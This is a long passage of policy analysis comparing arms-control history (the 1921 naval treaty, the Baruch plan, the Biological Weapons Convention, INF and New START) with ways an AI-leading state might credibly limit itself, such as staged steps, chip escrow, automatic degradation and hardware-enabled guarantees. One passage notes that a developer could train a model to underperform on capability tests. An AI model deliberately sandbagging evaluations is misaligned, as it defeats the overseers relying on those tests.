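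But Harding's threat was weaker than it sounded. Congress had pushed him into calling the conference and might never have paid to finish the ships he was trading away. The exchange was good for the United States because Hughes counted unfinished ships when he compared the navies. The final treaty let the United States and Britain each replace their old ships up to a limit of 525,000 tons, and Japan up to 315,000 tons.

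Japan had wanted 70% of America's strength in capital ships and accepted 60%. In exchange, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific. Hughes thought Congress would refuse to pay for big bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. But the concession mattered to Japan, because without them an American fleet would find it much harder to fight near Japanese waters. A historian quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2012) concludes that the concession gave Japan unchallengeable control there.

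The bargaining also weakened the original offer. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, one of its newest battleships. According to *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper report from December 1921, the Americans then agreed to finish two of their own new ships and scrap two older ones, while Britain could build two. Arms Control Wonk calls the ten-year building holiday a fiction. Even so, the three navies scrapped most of the ships on Hughes's list.

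The treaty made it difficult to bring those ships back. It gave each navy six months to strip a condemned ship of its guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). Within 18 months, the navy had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a practice target. A country at war could suspend most of its obligations, but not the ban on turning a scrapped ship back into a warship.

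The treaty itself was much easier to leave. It ran until the end of 1936, and any member could end it then by giving two years' notice. It had no inspectors, but governments had to tell each other when they began and finished new capital ships, and a battleship was too large to build in secret.

The treaty made one important exception to the scrapping by letting each country convert two of its condemned ships into aircraft carriers. The Americans turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both of which Hughes had wanted to scrap, and in 1941 they took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) explain in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that the treaty encouraged navies to build carriers because they had used most of their battleship allowance and little of their carrier allowance.

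The Americans had proposed no limit on naval aircraft, because a navy could easily adapt some types of civilian aircraft. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The major navies competed in these ships during the 1920s, failed to agree on limits in 1927, and reached an agreement only in 1930.

Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed two years later. By 1938 Japan had started two large carriers free of any limit, and Congress authorised another American carrier that year. The notice period gave the United States some warning, but not enough to finish a large ship. Two American carriers begun in 1934 took until 1937 and 1938 to enter service.

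The more important hedge was American industry. American and British leaders were confident that they could beat Japan in any later naval race, according to the US Naval Institute. A country that could outbuild its rivals risked less than they did by scrapping ships, provided it started rebuilding in time. The United States could scrap a large part of its fleet because it could keep its shipyards.

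### Atomic bombs, 1946

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and by the middle of the year it had about nine. An American committee had proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the most dangerous nuclear plants. Under the proposal, if one state seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs. Ford compares this form of deterrence to Schell's later plan.

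Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy, but only after the new system of control was working. Baruch also wanted to prevent permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishments for violators.

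Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out the details of control separately, and the veto would stay.

The sequence Baruch proposed protected the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors and halt its bomb project while the Americans still had their arsenal. If a later president had declared the controls inadequate and kept the bombs, the Soviet Union would have lost time and secrecy. It already regarded inspections as a cover for spying, and inspectors could have identified targets for American planners.

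The sequence Gromyko proposed put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. But the Americans would have kept their knowledge, and perhaps their factories for a while, so they could have made new bombs long before the Soviet Union made its first. Destroying the bombs was therefore less dangerous for the United States than it appeared, and less reassuring to Soviet leaders.

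The two governments could not easily solve the problem by taking small steps in turn, because the United States had bombs to destroy while the Soviet Union had only a research programme to stop. At Washington in 1921, Hughes could ask each navy for a list of ships. In 1946 the Soviet Union had nothing similar for American negotiators to count.

Neither side conceded much. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council blocked it. The United States kept its bombs and built more, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949.

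The order of the steps does not fully explain the failure. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the first Soviet reactor began working five days before the vote. He may have been unwilling to stop on any terms. Baruch's demand about the veto gave him another reason to refuse, since the Security Council's other members mostly sided with the United States.

The episode is better evidence of how little the leading state was willing to risk. The United States offered to give up its monopoly completely, but refused to give up any of it until it could check what its rival was doing. This caution is understandable, since the bomb was its most powerful weapon and had no substitute.

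### Biological weapons, 1969–92

President Richard Nixon took a different approach to biological weapons. On 25 November 1969, he announced that the United States would give them up, whatever other countries did. He ordered officials to plan the disposal of stocks and limited research to defensive work, such as vaccines. In early 1970, he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, and part of its main biological research base became a cancer laboratory.

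Nixon gave up little that the armed forces wanted. Biological weapons act slowly, and their effects depend on the weather, so commanders would have found them hard to use in battle. They were also cheap enough for poorer states to copy, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal had good reason to discourage others from developing them.

The United States kept that arsenal, which it could use to deter a biological attack, and a large stock of chemical weapons. Its defensive research also preserved much of the knowledge needed to start again. The country could therefore have reversed its decision over time, but it would have had to restore its production plants and make new weapons.

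Nixon's announcement helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972. It bans them from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has never had an inspection system. In 1986, its members agreed to exchange information about their defence laboratories and about outbreaks of disease, but many have not done so. According to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (Rodgers and Williams, 2023), 35 members sent in a report in 2003, and 98 of 185 did in 2022, the best year on record.

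The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it, many at institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

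American restraint did not reassure the people who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had hidden their own work more carefully. The United States had destroyed its weapons, but it had given Soviet officials no reliable way to confirm this. Those officials may have wanted biological weapons anyway, so it is impossible to know whether inspections would have changed their minds.

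The lack of inspections also made it hard to tell real violations from imagined ones. In 1981, the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons to communist forces in South-East Asia (the "yellow rain" affair). Rodgers and Williams consider a Soviet biological attack unlikely. Meanwhile, the much larger secret Soviet programme continued for another decade.

Soviet cheating did not lead the United States to rebuild its biological arsenal. Rodgers and Williams attribute this to a lack of political interest in having one. The United States could tolerate the cheating partly because it relied mainly on nuclear deterrence, and partly because the Soviet Union never attacked it with biological weapons. Nuclear deterrence would have been less useful against a secret attack, because the victim would have had to work out who was responsible.

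After Yeltsin's admission, experts suggested 21 ways to strengthen the treaty. Its members met in 1994 to discuss them but have never agreed on how to check compliance.

### Warheads in storage after the Cold War

When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union both had far more nuclear weapons than they needed. The United States dismantled thousands and took others out of service but kept them in storage. Ford describes the stored weapons as an insurance policy. In 1994, Defence Secretary William Perry spoke of balancing American leadership in disarmament with "hedging against an uncertain future".

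In September 2009, the American stockpile contained 5,113 warheads, and only about 2,000 of them were deployed on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. Many of the others were held in reserve and could return to service if relations with Russia worsened.

Storing warheads also helped the United States make up for its shrunken weapons factories, which mattered because Russia was still making new warheads. A Russian planner could see the stored warheads as a way for the United States to expand its deployed force quickly, and an American planner could see Russia's working factories in much the same way.

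For a time, the two governments tried to make their cuts harder to reverse. In 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin set up a joint group to study how to do this. In March 1997, they agreed on the outline of a treaty, START III, that would limit each country to 2,000 to 2,500 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2007. They also planned to negotiate measures to destroy warheads and prevent a rapid increase in their numbers. Earlier treaties had concentrated on missiles, bombers and submarines, so a country could comply without dismantling the warheads it removed from them.

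The United States and Russia planned to begin formal talks on START III once START II took effect, but it never did, and they never concluded START III. Instead, Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in 2002. It lowered the limit on deployed warheads to 1,700 to 2,200 by the end of 2012 but did not require either country to destroy any. The negotiators had discussed destroying the removed warheads but could agree only to allow storage. The treaty had no inspections of its own, and either side could leave with three months' notice. A group of states that favoured disarmament welcomed the cuts but objected that both countries could reverse them.

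A reserve matters more as deployed forces shrink. Suppose two countries each deploy 5,000 warheads and one has another 2,000 in storage, enough to increase its deployed force by 40%. If both cut their deployed forces to 500, the same reserve would let that country reach 2,500, five times as many as its rival. *Toward Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Pilat, 2024) makes the general point that rules acceptable at high numbers look quite different at low ones. Ideally, Pilat writes, restoring a dismantled weapon should take at least as much time and money as making a new one.

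The two countries tried something closer to this with plutonium. In an agreement signed in 2000, each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade material, together enough for about 17,000 weapons. Both later planned to turn it into reactor fuel. But the American fuel plant went far over budget, and the US government decided to mix the plutonium with other materials and bury it instead. Russia objected that the Americans could dig it up and recover it, and suspended the agreement in 2016, when relations were already poor. Rodgers and Williams conclude that a government can know how to make a cut irreversible and still fail to carry out the work.

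Neglect can make a weapons cut harder to reverse even when no agreement requires it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that a nuclear weapons industry lasts only if a government keeps funding it, training new staff and maintaining political support. If these efforts weaken, the industry starts to decline, and some of its practical knowledge is lost with the people who had it. The United States went through part of this decline after the Cold War, although it had not decided to disarm.

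Ukraine is often cited as a warning against giving up weapons. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, along with many shorter-range weapons. By 1996 Ukraine had sent them all to Russia in return for compensation and a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. But Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, and Ford thinks Ukraine could neither have maintained the weapons nor used them effectively. Ukrainian engineers might eventually have gained control, at great expense and against strong pressure from Russia and the United States. The case shows that a written assurance may be worth little once a state has given up its bargaining power. It doesn't show that a Ukrainian arsenal would have prevented the invasion, and it tells us little about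 how a leading state behaves, because Ukraine was never in a position to dominate Russia.

### Do flexible agreements last longer?

Rodgers and Williams define irreversibility as a quality of arms control that limits a state's capacity to rearm. States want the other side's cuts to last, but "irreversibility undermines a state's ability to hedge". This tradeoff is the paradox in their title, and an AI leader would face it too. They compare it with Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff over inspections.

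Researchers who examined six agreements concluded that the more flexible ones tended to last longer. They argue that governments find such agreements easier to approve at home and easier to keep when circumstances change.

| Agreement | What it limited | How a state could go back | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | Leave after giving notice; no inspectors to stop secret work | Still in force, despite Soviet cheating |
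| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Leave after giving notice, then build new missiles | The United States left in 2019 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991) | Many short-range nuclear weapons | Break a pledge that had no legal force | By 2023, the United States judged Russia's forces inconsistent with its pledges |
| Plutonium agreement (2000) | 34 tonnes of plutonium on each side | Stop disposing of it; recovering treated material would be harder | Russia suspended it in 2016 |
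| New START (2010) | Deployed long-range warheads, to 1,550 on each side | Leave, wait for the end date or return stored warheads to service | Expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear activities, in return for relief from sanctions | Resume restricted work using remaining facilities | The United States left in 2018 |

The evidence for their conclusion is thin. Rodgers and Williams deliberately chose agreements that differed in membership, purpose and outcome, and they call the study a "first cut". Cases chosen this way can suggest explanations, but they cannot show that flexibility caused the different outcomes. The Iran deal, for example, depended on American domestic politics in a way that the others did not. Agreements between the United States and Russia, whatever their terms, also suffered as relations worsened.

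The INF Treaty, which Rodgers and Williams call "a prime example of irreversible arms control", is a particularly awkward case for them. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection, yet the treaty stayed in force for 31 years. New START had an end date and let each country arrange its forces largely as it liked, but it lasted only 15 years, and Russia suspended its participation for the last three. Even if the INF Treaty stopped working in 2008, when the United States thinks Russia may have begun testing a banned missile, it had lasted 20 years.

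Withdrawal clauses cannot explain why some of these treaties outlasted others. As Rodgers and Williams point out, the Biological Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty and New START all let a member leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Every treaty in their sample let members leave, so the sample cannot show how long a treaty without a way out would last.

What an agreement achieves while it lasts also matters. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted half a century, but for much of that time one of its most powerful members was building the weapons it banned. A treaty without inspections may last because states can easily break it in secret. If so, a state that has given up its weapons has little reason to be reassured by how long the treaty has lasted.

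The study makes a stronger case that flexibility helps governments reach agreement in the first place. Sam Nunn, an influential senator, urged President Reagan to insist on a withdrawal clause in the INF Treaty because he feared that Soviet superiority in tanks might one day force the United States to rely on the banned missiles. The clause let the United States agree to destroy these missiles without promising never to build more.

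In August 2019, 16 days after leaving the treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. The treaty had never covered missiles launched from ships and submarines, so the United States had kept the technology in service at sea. The missiles destroyed under the treaty could not be recovered, but the United States had remained able to build something similar quickly.

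### When leaders were willing to give something up

In these cases, the United States was most willing to give up weapons when it had something else to rely on. It kept its shipyards and gained aircraft carriers in the 1920s, and it kept its nuclear weapons in 1969. In 1946 it had no substitute for the bomb, and it refused to give up any part of its arsenal first.

The United States also gave up military options more readily when it saw little future use for them. Commanders doubted the value of biological weapons, and Congress was unlikely to pay for bases in the western Pacific. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces interviewed by Rodgers and Williams, thinks agreements on plutonium and uranium for weapons succeeded because neither side needed to produce more. He gives less credit to inspections or treaty wording.

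The United States was sometimes willing to give up weapons it valued if other countries made matching cuts. Hughes was prepared to scrap nearly finished battleships if Britain and Japan scrapped theirs, and Reagan gave up modern missiles because the Soviet Union destroyed even more. But each country needed weapons to trade and a way to count them.

These few cases all involve the same leading state, so they cannot establish a rule. But they do suggest why an AI leader might be more reluctant. For now, a nuclear-armed leader could still deter an invasion without its most advanced AI. But the AI system a rival fears most is one that could defeat nuclear deterrence. If the rival secretly built such a system, the leader's nuclear weapons might no longer substitute for the AI it had given up.

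Governments also expect AI to become more useful, whereas American commanders had already lost interest in biological weapons by 1969. A nuclear weapons industry decays if the government stops supporting it, but companies would keep training AI engineers and buying chips for civilian uses even if the armed forces stopped using AI. The American negotiators of 1921 left aircraft out of their proposal for a similar reason, and aircraft later became more important at sea than the battleships the negotiators had limited.

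Matching cuts would also be harder to arrange for AI. Hughes could compare navies by tonnage, a crude measure that three governments accepted. Two governments could compare their stocks of AI chips, but a chip becomes more useful as algorithms improve. A follower with few advanced systems might also have little to destroy in return, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

A state that leads in AI may therefore find it easiest to give up capabilities that its armed forces barely want. Giving them up could still protect a rival, but the rival would learn little about the leading state's intentions.

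## Can an agreement bind the leader and still protect it?

A leader might give up something it values if the terms protected it against a rival that cheats. It could move in small steps, reserve a right to leave, place its chips in another country, or use chips with built-in limits. These arrangements fall between a bare promise and destruction.

### Giving up a little at a time

Suppose the leader would lose 100 if it gave up a capability completely and the rival then cheated. The two sides could instead make their concessions in ten equal steps. At each step, both might hand over a tenth of their chips and inspect each other before continuing. Once both pass a check, their concessions match, so only the current step puts the leader at risk. If the rival cheats and the next check reveals it, the leader stops and has lost 10.

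Let the completed deal be worth 15 to the leader, as before, and suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival intends to cheat. For simplicity, assume the leader gains nothing from a deal with a cheat. Giving up everything at once is then worth

0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 100 = −8

and the leader should refuse. With ten steps, the deal is worth 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10, and the leader should accept.

This works badly if the last step matters far more than the others. Nine steps might cover old models and spare chips, with a possible loss of 2 each, while the tenth covers the system that frightens the rival, with a possible loss of 82. A dishonest rival would keep its word on the first nine steps and cheat on the tenth, so its cooperation on minor matters would reveal little, as in Kydd's model.

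Cheating may also stay hidden through several checks. If the rival cheats from the start and only the fifth check reveals it, the leader has lost 50. More generally, if each check has a chance p of revealing the cheating, the leader's average loss is

10 × [1 − (1 − p)¹⁰] / p

| How the leader gives up the capability | Average loss if the rival cheats | Value of the deal to the leader |
|---|---|---|
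| All at once | 100 | −8 |
| Ten equal steps, with certain detection at the next check | 10 | 10 |
| Nine minor steps and a decisive tenth | 82 | −4.4 |
| Ten equal steps, with a 50% chance of detection at each check | 20 | 8 |
| Ten equal steps, with a 10% chance of detection at each check | 65 | −1 |

The last two rows are optimistic because they treat each check as an independent chance of detection. Inspectors who miss a secret data centre once will probably miss it again for the same reason. If they never find it, the leader loses the full 100, the same as if the leader had given up everything on the first day.

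The rival's temptation to cheat also grows as the deal nears its end. Suppose the rival values a ten-step deal at 1.5 per step and would gain 10 by cheating on any one step. At the first step, it would give up 15 to gain 10. By the fifth, it would give up only 9, so cheating would leave it better off. A leader that foresaw this would stop after the fourth step, but then the rival would have little to lose by cheating on the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first. To avoid this, the agreement has to provide benefits that continue after the last step, such as trade or shared use of AI. Here they would have to be worth at least 8.5 to the rival. With twenty steps, each half as large, 4.25 would be enough.

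*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, also finds that an agreement is more stable if states catch cheating quickly. In its model, a state that cheats restarts an AI race with a head start but brings back the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both sides. The agreement could hold if cheating gives a state at most a 75% chance of winning, both sides value winning at most 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

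These conditions leave little room for error. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 60%, cheating would be worth only 0.81. But a state that valued winning at twice the agreement would still be tempted to cheat with a 75% chance of winning, unless it thought the chance of catastrophe was at least a third.

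Staged steps take time, and AI progress can change their value along the way. With ten equal steps and a three-month check after each, the leader would reach the last step after 27 months. If the computing power needed to train a given model kept falling threefold a year, the leader's last tenth of chips could by then train a model at least as capable as all its chips could have trained at the start. The last step would therefore be decisive, even though it covered no more chips than the others. To prevent this, the two sides would have to make the early steps larger, check faster or restrict research as well.

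### Leaving with notice or on a fixed date

A withdrawal clause lets the leader leave the agreement if the rival becomes more hostile or the technology turns out to be safer than expected. Such clauses have helped governments accept arms control treaties. The rival benefits from the notice period. Suppose the leader must give six months' notice, may not start rebuilding until it has left, and then needs three months to rebuild. The rival would have nine months to prepare and would not need to detect the rebuilding.

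But an aggressive leader would ignore the notice requirement, rebuild in secret and announce its withdrawal afterwards, if at all, so the rival can count only on the warning its own monitoring provides. A long notice period could also hold an honest leader to the agreement while the rival was breaking out. The agreement could let a state leave at once after a proven violation and require long notice otherwise, but someone would then have to decide what counts as proof, and each side would have reason to dispute a decision against it.

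If the agreement has an expiry date, the leader gives up its options only for a known period. A five-year agreement might satisfy a rival that expected to catch up in three years. Patell and Guest suggest the two sides could use the time to negotiate a new international order. But if the rival expected to fall further behind, the agreement would only postpone the danger, and an aggressive leader could wait for it to expire.

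### Deterrence by the ability to rearm

When either side can leave an agreement, each has to consider how the other would respond. Schell's 1984 plan for nuclear disarmament was meant to keep the peace this way. No state could expect to gain by rearming, because the others could rebuild their arsenals too. Applied to AI, the plan would protect the leader without requiring it to hold a finished system that its rival would have to live with.

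Thomas Schelling objected that the arrangement would invite a race to rearm in a crisis. Suppose two disarmed states can each build a bomb in six months and would notice the other's work after one month. The state that starts first would be the only one armed for a month, and could use that time to threaten the other or bomb its factories. Neither may think this worth the risk in calm times, but in a crisis each has reason to start before the other does, and a false report of work at a factory could start the race. Two states with secure arsenals would not face the same pressure, since neither could disarm the other by moving first.

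As Ford notes, American officials have argued that a country able to produce more warheads can persuade its adversaries that an arms race isn't worth starting. This is reasonable for a competition that takes years, but it doesn't address Schelling's worry about what happens in a crisis lasting weeks.

AI feedback loops would probably make the race worse, because the first systems a state restored could help it restore and improve the rest. Suppose two states start rebuilding a month apart. If their AI doubles in capability every two months, the first state stays about 40% ahead. But suppose each doubling halves the time needed for the next, so that the first doubling takes four months, the second two, the third one and the fourth half a month. Seven months after the first state starts, it has completed three doublings and the second state has completed two. Two weeks later, the first state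 has completed four, while the second still has two.

Real progress would be less smooth, since both states would have to wait for chips and experiments. Aarne and Petrie suggest that limits on the computing power in each country's data centres could weaken the feedback. They also warn that a state with more computing power could still run more AI researchers, even if both sides accepted the same limit on model size.

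Finishing second in a race to rebuild might also matter more with AI than in Schell's world. A state that builds its first few bombs a month late can still deter an attack with them. Nobody knows whether a state with a slightly weaker AI system could deter one with a stronger system. However, an AI agreement would leave both sides their nuclear forces, so losing the race would be most dangerous if the winner's AI could defeat the loser's nuclear forces.

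Katzke and Futerman describe a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will. They also argue that an advance fast enough to be decisive would carry the highest risk of losing control of the AI. Both sides would therefore have strong reasons not to start rebuilding. But they would be least likely to trust each other in a crisis. The ability to rearm is therefore a safer deterrent if rebuilding takes long enough for each government to check a frightening report before acting on it.

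### Chips held in another country

If the leader puts down a deposit that it forfeits by attacking, a third party would have to hold the deposit and return it only if the leader keeps its promise. But Patell and Guest point out that if the leader got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait and attack the next day. Using chips as the deposit might avoid this problem, because the leader could leave them in another country indefinitely and still use them remotely to train and run AI. It would lose them if it broke its promise.

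Remote use is already common. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centres with Nvidia chips. But they don't fully control their access. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to several South-East Asian countries where Chinese companies had used them. Decisions made outside the host country could likewise hurt a leader that relied on chips abroad.

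Escrow could still leave the leader much better off than destruction. In the earlier example, a leader that destroyed its whole capability lost 20 on average, because it had a 20% chance of needing something worth 100. If it kept the capability in escrow and the host had a one-in-four chance of cutting off access in an emergency, it would lose only 5 on average. With the deal worth 15, escrow would be worthwhile unless the leader expected the host to cut off access in more than three out of four emergencies.

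Putting chips in escrow protects the rival less than destroying them would. A leader with a million chips could place 900,000 abroad and still have 100,000 at home, along with copies of its models. Losing the 900,000 might prevent it from running AI across its whole economy and armed forces, but it would need far fewer chips to design a weapon or plan a cyberattack. It could also do this work on the chips in escrow before it attacked, unless someone could check how they were being used.

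AI-driven growth could still make any politically acceptable deposit trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Deposited chips lose value with each new generation, so the leader would have to keep adding new ones for the threat of losing them to matter.

A powerful enough leader might also take its deposit back by force. The host could respond by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. This would be harder than attacking the rival alone, but the host would need the courage to act against a country that might be about to dominate the world. The host would also have to resist the rival, which could pressure it to disconnect the leader during a crisis.

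### Automatic punishment

A host government could hesitate, so Patell and Guest also consider "automatic degradation", a punishment that would need no decision at the time. If sensors detected a first strike by the leader, a system would lock or destroy some of the leader's most important assets, perhaps by cutting power to military data centres.

The closest precedent they find is the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. If a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, UN sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Punishment was the default, so a divided Council could not prevent it by failing to agree. But the Council could still stop sanctions from returning by mistake. An AI leader with a similar power might use it to escape punishment for a real breach, but without that power, nobody could stop punishment triggered by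 a false alarm.

The rival would be safer only if the leader stood to lose enough. If exploiting its advantage is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, and the sensors would detect 80% of first strikes, the assets it would lose upon detection must be worth at least 125 to deter it. The leader must also lose them before it has won. It could still build new AI systems without such a switch. Patell and Guest suggest treating an attempt to do this as another trigger, but inspectors or sensors would then have to recognise AI development as well as an attack.

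The leader keeps full use of its AI until something sets off the system, so its main worry is a false trigger. If the chance of a false alarm were only one in 10,000 each day, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be about 31%. A rival might also cause one deliberately, then attack while the leader's systems were down. Patell and Guest think forging a secure message may be harder than jamming one. But with radar and other physical sensors, faking an attack may be easier than hiding one.

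A temporary lock would make a false alarm less harmful, because the leader might lose its data centres for two weeks instead of permanently. But an aggressive leader could accept that loss in order to win, so a temporary lock would also give the rival less protection.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council could remotely disable chips before anyone had attacked, if it couldn't confirm that a country was complying. If inspectors couldn't adequately monitor chips, the country would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Acting earlier gives a rival more time to respond, but an honest leader could lose the use of its chips because a camera failed or inspectors couldn't reach a building.

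### Limits built into the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding two components to AI chips. One, a guarantee processor, would sit between the chip and the outside world, read the data and instructions passing in both directions, and issue signed statements about the chip's work. By combining statements from many chips, a leader could show that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or how the model worked.

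A sealed enclosure would protect the chip and the processor. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign statements. It could also permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

States could use these devices only to verify each other's behaviour, or also to enforce rules. With verification alone, the leader could break the agreement at any time, but the rival would find out quickly. With enforcement, the chips would not run forbidden computations. All the states with approval rights would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after a set period, perhaps three months, and the chips would lock if their owner had not installed a new version by then. A leader that could manufacture its own chips might still leave the agreement by making ordinary ones, but this would take time and give the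 rival a chance to react.

Enforcement binds the leader more tightly, but it may also remove the leader's protection. If changing the rules requires the rival's signature, the leader can't lift the limits in an emergency the rival caused. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips. That state could keep everyone else bound by blocking changes. If no approved version remained in force, it could even shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign a new one.

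They suggest letting some of the approving states extend the old rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. But if one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres. If there were three approving states and a majority had to sign, any two could threaten the third.

Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable in most cases, because a state that detects cheating can immediately stop observing the limits too. The exception is a world where a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage. If states checked each other almost continuously, a cheating state might have only hours to gain that advantage, and Aarne and Petrie did not find it very plausible in 2025 that one could succeed so quickly.

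Both sides would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs did not match. Each bloc could then rely on its own processor even if the other bloc's processor had a hidden flaw. They would still need an enclosure they both trusted, perhaps made of two layers, one from each bloc. Inspectors would have to watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished chips.

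No leader can offer such a system yet. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected that strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, still lists both as needing research and development, along with hardware off-switches and remote disablement. Most of the mechanisms it considers highly feasible only monitor chips or help officials enforce rules. Software cannot yet substitute for this hardware. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that purely cryptographic proofs still require an extremely large amount of computation for AI.

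Retrofitting existing hardware and changing its firmware may be quicker but less secure than designing new chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both approaches. Early systems might depend on locks, seals and security cameras, which could help states that already had some trust in each other but would be a weak defence against a government determined to tamper with its own chips.

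Even simple location tracking was controversial in 2026. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to track advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not confirm his account. The Standard reports that Nvidia later said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology. Location tracking is useful against smugglers, but a rival can't learn from it what the leader is doing with its chips.

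### Giving up only the most threatening capability

The leader could keep its general-purpose AI and give up only the abilities that most threaten the rival. Petrie and colleagues suggest that secure chips could test a model regularly during training and stop the training if the model scored above an agreed limit. The leader might accept a limit on its models' ability to locate submarines, for example. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the test, and detecting this is a difficult unsolved problem. For dual-use abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, no one can tell from the computation alone whether the owner means to attack or defend.

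It may be easier to limit the weapons that AI helps to produce. Patell and Guest discuss missiles that would disable themselves on entering a particular country's airspace. Such a missile would only have to determine its location, whereas one designed to fire only in response to an attack would have to verify that an attack had really happened. The leader could keep all its AI and still use the missile elsewhere. But the missile couldn't be used to retaliate against the rival, so a leader that limited its whole arsenal this way would lose its deterrent.

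The leader could also promise not to develop particular technologies that threaten nuclear deterrence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, is a precedent. Aarne and Petrie think similar limits on foreseeable technologies might be feasible even without special chips. Unforeseen technologies would be much harder to limit, because the rival might have to monitor the leader's entire research system to be sure that nobody was developing one.

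By the time an unexpected threat appeared, the rival might also be too weak to demand new limits. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to press early for guarantees that preserve the balance of power, and leaders to prefer narrower promises that let them keep their advantage. A narrow ban is most likely to reassure a rival that expects to catch up before the leader can find another route to dominance.

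Sharing access to AI could make a narrow promise more acceptable. In one version, the leader would let the rival run the leader's best models on secure chips that the rival controlled. The rival could use the models privately, and the leader could not withdraw them, but the rival could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The leader would keep its own AI for emergencies while the gap between them narrowed. This would again depend on chips that nobody has yet built, and the rival might be able to extract a model from a single compromised device.

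### Where the risk goes

Staged steps and narrow bans can reduce the tradeoff between being believed and keeping a way back. Small steps limit what the leader can lose before it discovers cheating, and a well-chosen ban reduces the danger to the rival more than it reduces the leader's protection. Verification also helps, because a state that learns of cheating sooner can keep less in reserve. All three fail if the rival can hide what matters most.

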